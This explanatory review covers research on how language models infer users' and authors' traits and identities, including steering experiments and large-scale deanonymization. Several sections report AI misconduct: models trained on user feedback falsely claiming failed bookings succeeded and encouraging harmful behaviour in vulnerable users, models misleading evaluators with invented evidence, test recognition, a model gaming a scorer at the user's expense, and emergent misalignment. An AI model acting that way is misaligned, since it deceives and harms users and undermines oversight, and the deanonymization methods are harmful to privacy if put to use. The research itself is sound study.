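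How impressive 73% is depends on how often the model assumes each gender. If its answers assumed a man in 70% of the conversations, a decoder that always output "male" would agree 70% of the time, regardless of its input. Choi and colleagues also made the task easier by using only conversations in which the model assumed the same gender when asked for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and when asked for an obituary.

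Gender in Llama 3.1 8B was also the only case in which the researchers could measure revealed beliefs in real conversations, because they found no suitably neutral requests for other traits or for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Many requests had a strong bias of their own. When asked for a third-person story about the user, for example, the Llama models almost always wrote about a woman. For the 70B model, the researchers could compare the decoder only with the user's true gender, which it matched 47% of the time. Asking the model directly matched it 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice question. The decoder did much better than asking, but 47% is poor for a trait with two common values. The 6% is so far below chance that the model was probably avoiding the question.

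### When a decoder reads well but steers badly

Choi and colleagues also used their decoders to steer the model. They edited the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder output a different trait, then put the edited activations back into the model and checked its answers. They compared a decoder that read a single middle layer with one that read every layer. The two identified traits about equally well, but only the all-layer decoder steered the model well. Edits made with the single-layer decoder changed the decoder's output but had much less effect on the model's behaviour.

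A decoder trained on a more general dataset also read traits almost perfectly in one test but was much worse at steering. These failures are a good reason not to treat a decoder's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the information the decoder reads. Some changes to the activations could evidently make the single-layer decoder report a different trait but had little effect on the model.

In another experiment, the researchers chose what to edit without using the decoder. They traced which neurons (individual units in the network) influenced the model's prediction of a user's country, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one prompt, a user says they can't start the day without kimchi stew, then asks for a summary of their life that includes their country. Amplifying the France neurons made the model more likely to write "France". The decoder's output changed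 roughly in line with the model's, although the decoder had never been trained on edits like these.

Together these experiments show that Llama 3.1 8B can hold an adjustable representation of facts about a user. But both kinds of steering used invented self-descriptions full of stereotypes, such as the kimchi stew, and these contain much stronger cues than most real messages.

### From artificial cues to real conversations

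A probe trained on obvious cues may not work on ordinary conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested this with tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They added a cue about the user to ordinary requests and trained probes to detect it. On new requests with the same kind of cue, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives common and rare groups equal weight. On natural conversations they scored only 0.39 to 0.43. The study covers 13 traits with two to six possible values each, so random guessing would be right about 34% of the time on average. That percentage isn't the same measure as the probes' score, but the probes seem to have lost most of their predictive ability. Probes trained on natural conversations scored at least 0.70 on other natural conversations.

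The drop may exaggerate the difference between artificial and natural cues, because the definition of a right answer changed too. For artificial cues, the right answer was the trait the cue expressed, while for natural conversations it was the model's own answer to multiple-choice questions about the user. The "natural" data also combined about 27,000 real conversations with about 31,000 adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. Still, a probe that is almost perfectly accurate on artificial cues needs further testing before anyone relies on it for real users.

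For steering, Holmov and colleagues trained a system to compress the model's 4,096 activations into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation, had to use these numbers to give the same answers about the user as the original. This training selects information the model can use to answer such questions, whereas an ordinary probe selects whatever predicts the label.

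In Llama, steering with the compressed numbers changed the model's answer about the targeted trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the original activations directly and 13% for a random direction of the same length. The advantage over a random direction was smaller in Qwen, where the random direction changed 27% of answers and steering with the compressed numbers changed about twice as many.

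The steering was not very selective. When the researchers targeted one trait in Llama, the answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time on average. The method may be imprecise, or the model's guesses about different traits may depend on each other, as guesses about income and education reasonably could. The 78% measures changes in answers to questions about the user, not changes in ordinary help. Holmov and colleagues give examples of ordinary answers changing, such as a different film recommendation, but don't show how often this happens.

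### The user or the topic?

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tests whether cues about a user's group change ordinary recommendations. The researchers wrote pairs of matched conversations. In one, the simulated user gave cues to a group, such as mentioning Kwanzaa or using teenage slang, and in the other the user made neutral remarks. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films. The researchers tested five tuned models on cues to nine groups, with 50 pairs per group. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a white user changed none.

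They then measured how far each cue had moved the activations:

> signal = size of (activations with cue − activations without cue) / size of activations for the request alone

The signal was usually larger in conversations where the recommendations changed more. The correlation was as high as 0.87 in Llama 3 8B for cues suggesting an Asian user, but it was much weaker where cues had little effect on the recommendations. Some correlation was to be expected, because the researchers measured the signal in layers they had chosen for carrying the cue's effect to the output.

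Removing the direction provides stronger evidence than adding it. If removal suppresses a cue's influence, the direction must have played a part in the cue's normal effect, which adding a direction can't establish. Yan and colleagues report that removal could suppress a cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased stereotyping. When a conversation contained cues to two traits, their success in removing one trait's influence without the other's depended heavily on the model and the trait.

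As with the festival story that Neplenbroek and colleagues got from Llama, the topic alone could explain the result. A model might recommend films about Black Americans just because Kwanzaa came up, and removing the direction would suppress that effect too. To test this, researchers could have the user mention Kwanzaa but explain that they are a white teacher preparing a lesson. If the activations and recommendations changed just as much as before, the topic would be the more likely cause.

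A cue that doesn't change the topic avoids this problem. A forum post, *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, reports testing Llama 3.2 3B on hundreds of pairs of messages, each pair differing in exactly one feature. Adding or changing one emoji moved the model's internal estimate of the user's gender more than any other edit. An emoji needn't change what a message is about, so this is closer to inferring a user's traits from their style. But the estimate came from a probe, which may have learned to detect the emoji itself, and a change in the probe's reading doesn't show that the model's answer would also change.

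The evidence that models hold an internal picture of the user is therefore strongest for obvious cues and weakest for writing style, the cue that matters most for inferring things about an author. All of this evidence comes from tuned models.

### Whether an informed user would approve

Choi and colleagues judge whether a model should tailor its answers by asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the tailoring. This test is hard to apply when the inference itself is sensitive. In an example from Holmov and colleagues, a model recommends cheaper travel after they change its estimate of the user's income from middle to low. A user with little money might welcome the cheaper hotels but resent the model for guessing their income. A richer user whose income the model underestimates would also get the cheaper hotels, without knowing why. The test works only if users can find out what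 the model has assumed about them, which is partly why Choi and colleagues want to make user models visible.

In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher or works for certain AI organisations. The models can report lower confidence about their own behaviour, be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often. The effects vary by model and by individual.

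A researcher who studies misuse might well endorse the reduced suspicion, because it means fewer pointless refusals. But the test leaves out anyone whom a harmful answer might hurt, and an impostor who copied the researcher's style would endorse the behaviour too. The test is therefore a poor guide when tailoring puts other people at risk. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) take a broader approach in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, drawing on three schools of moral philosophy to judge when this kind of tailoring is appropriate.

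A researcher evaluating the model would probably object to getting a lower confidence figure than other users, because the results wouldn't describe how the model behaves with anyone else. But if the lower figure is more accurate, ordinary users are the ones with grounds for complaint, since they are told the model is more reliable than it is. They can't object because they never see the tailoring. Researchers could try to avoid the problem by hiding their names and email addresses, but Zhong and colleagues note that models can identify some authors from their writing style alone.

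## How a trained skill can serve an untrained task

Suppose training has made a model good at telling whether it is talking to a child or a doctor, so that it can fit its answers to the reader. Someone then pastes in an anonymous letter and asks how old the author is. Nobody trained the model to answer that question, and whether its earlier training helps depends on what that training changed.

### Four routes

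The model may make one estimate and use it for several outputs. If it infers from the wording that the writer is probably a child, it could use that estimate both to choose simpler words and to answer when someone asks for the writer's age. To test this, researchers could alter the activations that carry the estimate and check whether the vocabulary and the stated age change together. Holmov and colleagues took a first step toward this test when their steering changed Llama's answers about its users and, in a few examples, its ordinary help.

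Training could also improve an estimate the model already makes. A model that can tell a child's writing from an adult's 70% of the time might reach 80% after RLHF because better guesses earned more reward. To support this, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after RLHF, on kinds of text that its training didn't cover. They would have to get the best possible performance from both versions, since a base model may do badly just because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question.

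A habit learned on one narrow task may also spread to others. A model that was rewarded for guessing the expertise of people with medical questions might start guessing about everyone, including people whose writing it proofreads. The best evidence would come from comparing two copies of a model whose training was identical except that only one copy saw the medical examples. If only that copy guesses about writers while proofreading, the habit has spread.

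Or training might leave the skill alone and change how willing the model is to use it. The share of letters for which a model names the right author is

> share named correctly = share attempted × accuracy when it attempts

A model that attempts 20% of letters and gets 60% of those right names 12% correctly. If training makes it attempt 80% at the same accuracy, it names 48% correctly, so a test that counts only correct names would show a fourfold improvement in a skill that hasn't changed. Researchers can check for this by making both versions of the model guess every time. If the difference disappears, only willingness to guess changed. Willingness can also fall. Panda and colleagues found that GPT-5 almost always refuses to guess users' demographics, which may be an example.

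### A guess about the user's native language

A comment on an internet forum claims that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests, shows the model identifying a native Russian speaker from six bland words of English. This sounds like a striking case of author inference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one example, a distressed user writes that their mother is asleep in the next room and that they are drinking vodka, and the model answers in Russian. Anthropic examined the activations with an *activation oracle*, which puts them into words much as Choi and colleagues' decoder does, and with a second method that detects individual concepts. Both methods detected Russian at "next", the sixth word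 of the message, well before the user mentions vodka.

So the comment is right about the six words. But the card says only that the model "assumed" the user's native language was Russian, not whether this was correct. Anthropic also looked closely at just five conversations, which it chose because the model had switched languages in them, so they can't show how often such guesses are right.

Three months later, Anthropic returned to the case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a pair of models, in which one turns activations into a written description and the other tries to rebuild the activations from it. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model being studied still answered in Russian. In all five conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual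 language long before the model used it, and they hardly mentioned other foreign languages. Such descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims. In these conversations, the language was a recurring theme and matched the one the model went on to use.

Because these signs often appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected a fault in the example answers used for tuning. They later found training data that fitted their suspicion. The fault would have taught the model to guess in the following way:

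1. The developer has a prompt in Russian with an answer in Russian.
2. Someone or some program translates the prompt into English but leaves the answer in Russian.
3. Training adjusts the model to predict the answer from the prompt. Nothing in the prompt asks for Russian, so the model can only do better by noticing traces of Russian in the English, such as a missing article or an unusual phrase.
4. When a real user's English contains similar traces, the model becomes more likely to answer in Russian.

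An invented example shows how much guessing the language of an answer can reduce training error. Training on examples measures error as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right next token. Suppose faulty answers come in five languages equally often. A model that recognises a faulty prompt but can't tell the language gives each one 20%, for an error of 1.61 at the token that reveals the language. A model that gives 80% to one language and 5% to each of the others, and is right about the most likely language 80% of the time, has an average error of 0.78. Almost all of this benefit comes from a guess made before the answer begins, because once the first word is in Russian, for example, the rest will obviously be in Russian too.

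The model would also have to judge whether a prompt was faulty, since most English prompts presumably had English answers. If one example in 1,000 was an English prompt with a Russian answer, and some phrase was 200 times as common in those prompts as in the rest, a prompt containing that phrase would have about a 17% chance of a Russian answer. A model that learned this would occasionally switch languages, as the early versions did.

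Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, says that the training data "caused" the behaviour. The paper says only that finding the data "corroborated" the hypothesis. It is hard to think of another reason for an assistant to answer English in Korean, so the data were very probably the cause. The decisive test would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and see whether the switching stopped.

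The case supports the idea that training can accidentally reward a model for reading its user, but it is no evidence that human feedback does so, because this can happen without any rater preferring anything. The faulty pairs rewarded recognising the language a text had been translated from, and the model then applied this skill to people who may have written in English themselves. Pretraining on text by people from all over the world had probably already taught the model to recognise Russian-sounding English. If so, the faulty pairs mostly taught it to use that ability. Asking a version from before this tuning to name the source language of translated prompts would show how much of the skill was already there.

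### Users who reward bad advice

Training on user approval can also teach a model to tell users apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the tuned version of Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in about 128,000 opening situations, from political questions to therapy-style conversations. In each round, the model talked to these users, then trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst.

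When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

In another experiment, the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in the first group rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users, whose descriptions suggested independence, did not reward this encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its answers differed even between two prompts in which only the user's character traits had changed.

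Being rare doesn't protect the vulnerable 2% of users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose these users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 5% of the time. A model that always gives good advice has an approval rate of 79.0%. If it gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users, the rate rises to 80.2%. A developer might barely notice the 1.2-point rise, but approval among the vulnerable users triples. The formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, so the best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how many users send prompts like it. The model has fewer chances to learn from a rare kind of prompt, but that may only delay the result.

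When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests didn't reveal the problem, because the trained model scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped falsely claiming success and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

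Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. They didn't experiment on people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The harmful behaviour appeared in both Llama and Google's Gemma 2 models, including a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

The experiment is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to use information about a reader. It is weaker evidence that the reward makes the model better at inferring that information, because the prompts described the users. The model still learned to target the vulnerable group when the descriptions didn't call its members gullible, so it could apparently exploit other differences between the groups. A harder test would remove the descriptions and leave only the users' writing style.

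Williams and colleagues also explain why paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. They make an exception for raters who judge their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF, because the model can learn about those raters from their messages.

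### Answers that convince without being correct

Williams and colleagues supported their simulations by citing an experiment with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training for approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and one built from the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

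Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. Correctness barely changed, but the judgements did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
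|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Each question about a passage had two possible answers, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. After the model was trained with the reward built for the task, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They reported that the model defended its wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence.

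These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. Carroll had also co-led the study with simulated users, which relied on the result. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their own evidence "not comprehensive" because they reran only that setting. Wen has defended the setup as realistic, according to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* by a reader who disagrees.

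The figures in the table therefore apply to these particular models and are a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. Even if they generalized, we could learn little from them about audience adaptation, because the models had no information about the person who would judge them, and invented evidence can fool any freelancer in a hurry.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. One can think of it as an inference about the reader, since the reader who matters in a test is the person or system that scores the answer. An artificial scenario suggests that this reader is an examiner, much as childish spelling suggests that the reader is a child.

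Training can make this recognition more common. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. But that run focused on capabilities, so it isn't evidence about human feedback. If anything, it shows that a model can become more alert to who is reading even when it isn't being trained to win a rater's approval. The rise could also mean either that the model got better at recognising tests or that it just mentioned its suspicions more often.

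Training tasks may give the model some practice at recognizing tests. Anthropic monitored concepts related to being tested while it trained Opus 4.6, and found them active in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. One source was long, increasingly emotional conversations meant to teach the model to resist sycophancy. Others were tasks the model had come to believe were impossible, such as proving a false theorem or querying an empty database. In most of these cases, the model voiced its suspicion.

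Counting only what models say probably underestimates how often they recognise a test. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 behaved well and never mentioned a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions from its activations that referred to the situation as "a constructed scenario". Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed as one would expect. Signs of awareness were more common in tests than in real use, and they became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

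In a small experiment, Opus 4.6 fitted its answer to the scorer at the user's expense. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The researchers then took the written description of the model's activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted the edited description back into activations and used them to steer the model. It gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction. Evidently, an internal representation of what the scorer rewarded affected the answer. However, the formula stated the reward openly, so the model had little to infer, and its behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

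### From a narrow habit to a broad one

The best-known example of narrow training with broad effects involves insecure code rather than reading users. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For instance, it gave dangerous advice and said that AI should rule over people. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different models and other kinds of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice.

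In one comparison, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples showed almost none of the wider bad behaviour. That behaviour therefore seems to have come more from what the original examples implied about the assistant, such as a willingness to harm the person asking, than from the code itself.

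These experiments used example answers, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in environments a developer uses for real training. The spread isn't inevitable, however. Opus 4.6 misreported the output of a faulty calculation tool, but Anthropic found no evidence that this had led to other forms of deception.

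The experiment with simulated users is closer to audience adaptation. Williams and colleagues report that harmful behaviour learned in one situation consistently carried over to similar ones, such as those involving a different harmful habit, and often to quite different settings. Yet the same training often did not change scores on the standard sycophancy and toxicity tests. So a trained habit can spread to some untrained tasks but not to others that look just as closely related.

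If a habit of sizing up the user spread in the same way, a model might start commenting on authors unprompted, or let a guess about a job applicant's background affect its summary of their letter. That would change what the model tends to do without making its guesses more accurate, and naming the author of an anonymous letter requires accuracy.

### Whether raters' own traits pass through

Human feedback might also make a model resemble its raters in ways unrelated to the task. For example, if British raters compared answers about gardening and cooking, a model trained on their choices might lean towards British opinions on politics. Nobody would have planned this or been able to predict it by reading the gardening answers.

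The evidence that a trained skill can serve an untrained task comes mainly from AI judges. It builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, told to love a particular animal, such as cats, acted as the judge. They compared the probability this judge gave each list with the probability a neutral judge gave it, and labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They then trained the neutral copy on these choices and asked it to pick its favourite from five animals.

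The model favoured the judge's animal more after training on the judge's choices, and less after training on the same choices with the labels swapped. For cats, the gap between the two versions was about eleven times as large with direct preference optimisation, which uses both the preferred and the rejected list, as with simple imitation of one list. The effect was weakest for pandas. The method also magnifies the judge's bias by subtracting everything the biased and neutral judges have in common, whereas an ordinary rater's choices would reflect all their other preferences too.

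Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage by using the judge's full score as the reward. Their models wrote invented words or numbers, and each run had a judge that preferred one animal. They compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals, in 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of text and pair of animals, two of which failed a validity check. In 17 of the other 46, the model's preference shifted detectably towards its judge's animal, with a false discovery rate of 5%, so roughly one in 20 such findings should be a false alarm. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the shift disappeared.

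The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs, which is often too little to change which animal the model names. But Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these dispositions appeared in the trained models' answers.

Kim and Choi's explanation makes a similar effect less likely with human raters. A judge's preference for an animal affects which strings of numbers score well, but the trained model shifts towards that animal only if those strings also push it that way. Judges from a different family of models favoured other strings, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them. People are less like the trained model than any of these judges, so there is little reason to expect their hidden preferences to favour the outputs that would shift the model towards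 those preferences.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) seems to point the other way, since it found that traits can pass between models with different architectures and different pretraining data. But in that study, the student learned from the teacher's own text or its probabilities for each token. Both carry far more information than a choice between two answers, which conveys at most one bit.

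A model can, however, learn from traits that show up in the text. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested preference data biased towards textual markers that the researchers describe as gender-coded or race-coded. Direct preference optimisation picked up the bias in every model and setting they tried, and a correction removed most of it. If British raters prefer British spelling, a model trained on their choices would probably learn it much as it learns to use bullet points.

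Training on human raters' choices in neutral conversations has so far produced little beyond such surface habits. In one informal experiment, students trained separate copies of a model on choices by American, British, Chilean and Mexican raters. The American and British copies differed slightly in formatting, such as how often they used colons, but no copy's opinions moved reliably towards those common in its raters' country. With only about 600 choices per country and a very small model, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

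Even a large effect would be different from skill at inferring things about people, because a model could fully learn British raters' tastes and still be unable to tell that a letter's author was British.

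## How well models infer who wrote a text

Forum writers use the word *truesight* for a language model's ability to infer who wrote a text, but the word covers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. One is inferring a trait, such as whether the author of an anonymous letter is British. Another is picking the author from a list of known candidates, and the third is naming the author without a list.

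A model can often guess an author's traits correctly without reading the text, because it can always name the most common group. When the task is to name the author, a random choice from a list of 20 candidates is right 5% of the time, and a random guess without a list is almost never right. Even a few correct names without a list therefore look impressive, but the model may have used something other than style to find them.

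### What can pass for recognising style

A model that weighed its evidence correctly would judge each possible author by

> P(author | text) ∝ P(author) × P(content | author) × P(wording | author, content)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Only the last factor concerns style. Content includes the topic and any names. A text about Finnish mathematics competitions has few plausible authors, and if it also mentions an employer and a home town there may be only one. If the text is already public, the model may have memorised the wording together with the author's name, which takes no sense of style.

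P(author) is how likely each person is to be the author before the model processes the text, and informal tests can distort it. People who ask a chatbot to guess an author often paste in their own writing, and those who publish the results tend to be bloggers or AI researchers. Suppose any of 20 bloggers could have written a passage, and its wording fits them all equally well. If one of them is ten times as likely as each of the others to be testing a chatbot, the probability that she wrote it is 10/29, or 34%. A model that always names the most likely author would name her every time, so she would see a perfect score even though her wording did not distinguish her from the other 19.

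### Traits from dating profiles

*Language Models Model Us* tested how well gpt-3.5-turbo could infer the writers' traits from essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012. Most of its experiments used 300 profiles, with about 300 words from each. The users had stated their own traits, so the researchers could check the model's answers. They also calculated a *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and an even split between two answers scores 0.5.

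| Trait | Accuracy of guessing the commonest group | Model's accuracy | Brier score from population shares alone | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The model did well on the first three traits but much worse than a constant answer on sexuality. For age, it was right more often than the baseline but had a worse Brier score because it was too confident when wrong. Rescaling its probabilities to match how often it was right improved the Brier score for age to 0.31.

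Dating profiles are about their authors, so much of the model's accuracy could come from content. For example, someone who mentions working as an engineer reveals a good deal about their education. To check for the most obvious giveaways, the researchers dropped every profile that contained words indicating the author's gender, and accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on student essays too recent for the model to have seen in training. Those students wrote on set topics, so this result is better evidence that the model uses more than an author's choice of subject, though the examples students choose can still reveal a lot about them.

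The post also describes an earlier study, *Beyond Memorization* by Staab and colleagues (2023), which had models infer Reddit users' traits from their posts and found that larger models consistently did better. The study compared the models' answers with human investigators' inferences, not with facts the users had supplied. A model could therefore score well by making the same guesses as the investigators, even when those guesses were wrong. In a brief comparison, *Language Models Model Us* found no clear difference between an old version of GPT-3.5 and a newer GPT-4 model.

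### Linking an anonymous account to a person

Traits become more dangerous in combination because few people share the same job, town and hobbies. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) first tested agents, models that can search the web by themselves. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts, the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, and the agent tried to identify the user. It found 226 of the 338, a *recall* of 67%. Its *precision*, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

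The researchers also ran the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers had to check the names by hand and judged nine correct, though they could not be certain.

The writer's style contributed little to these results, because the agent worked from a summary of facts about the person, not from the person's prose. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, quotes the team's own account, in which models infer where people live, what they do and what interests them, "then search for you on the web". Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the search engine's workings are hidden, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

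They built a second system to study the steps separately, which matches accounts within a fixed pool of candidates. One model extracts facts from the posts, a search finds the profiles closest in meaning, and another model reasons about the best few and gives a confidence level. This system found 45.1% of the matches between Hacker News and LinkedIn at 99% precision, but only 4.4% without the reasoning step. An older method, adapted from one that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings, found 0.1%. Linking the same person's comments in different film communities on Reddit was much harder, and the system found only 2.8% of those matches at 99% precision.

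People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say they are probably easier to find than most. The main tests also include only people who have a match in the pool. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, about 0.46% of searches give a wrong name. If the system made mistakes at that rate for people who aren't in the pool, and only one anonymous account in 100 had a match there, 0.45% of searches would give the right name and 0.46% a wrong one. Precision would fall to about half.

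### Naming an author from one text

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave recent models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search, a candidate list or samples of the authors' writing. The table shows the share of texts for which each of four models, all released between September and November 2026, named the right author.

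| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Public reviews from open-review journals | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| New papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
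| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| New Reddit comments of at least 200 words (exact username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |

Guessing at random from the full list of 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right only 0.03% of the time. Nobody had published who wrote which review, so the models could not have memorised the authorship. Nor could a model do well by assuming that the tester was the author. The figure for public reviews is low partly because of AI, since a detector labelled about half of them as machine-written. Among the rest, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

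Content explains some of this success, and Desai and colleagues tried to find out how much. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the 106 public reviews that cited the reviewer's own papers, compared with 17% of the others. Opus 5.5 was tested on 34 recent papers that appeared to be human-written. When it saw only five keywords and had to name two researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When it saw the full text and was asked who wrote it, it succeeded for 76% of the papers. Knowing the field could therefore account for most of the success with papers. The remaining 23 points needn't come from style either, because a full text contains methods, opinions and citations that an abstract leaves out.

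Topic mattered much less for the public reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% with the review itself. The reviews evidently contained other clues to who wrote them, which could be style, a pet objection or a plain statement by the reviewers about themselves. One reviewer in the collection wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", and Fable 5.2 cited those words when it named him.

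Rewriting the texts is a more direct test of wording. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, and Opus 5.5 then tried again to identify the author. Opus's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the private reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. If the rewriting removed all the style and none of the content, more than half of the model's success with private reviews would depend on wording, and about a tenth of its success with papers. These shares are rough because the rewriting probably did neither perfectly. It can blur a telling detail or leave a favourite phrase intact. The researchers ran neither this test nor the topic test on the ICML reviews, where their ethics approval didn't cover it.

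People who publish a lot are most at risk of being identified. Fable 5.2 named the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same community over a year, compared with 13% for users with 1 to 50 and 2% for users with none. It named the author of every story by someone with at least 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site for rating books, but of only 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. Anyone who wants to unmask people can also use the model's stated confidence to pick out the answers likely to be right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

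### The tests of April 2026

Some months earlier, less careful tests of Claude Opus 4.7 had drawn attention to this skill. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper describes pasting in 125 words from an unpublished column about foreign political television. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Claude also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review and, after about 500 words, a fantasy novel. ChatGPT got the film review right too, and both models named her from a college application essay she had written 15 years before.

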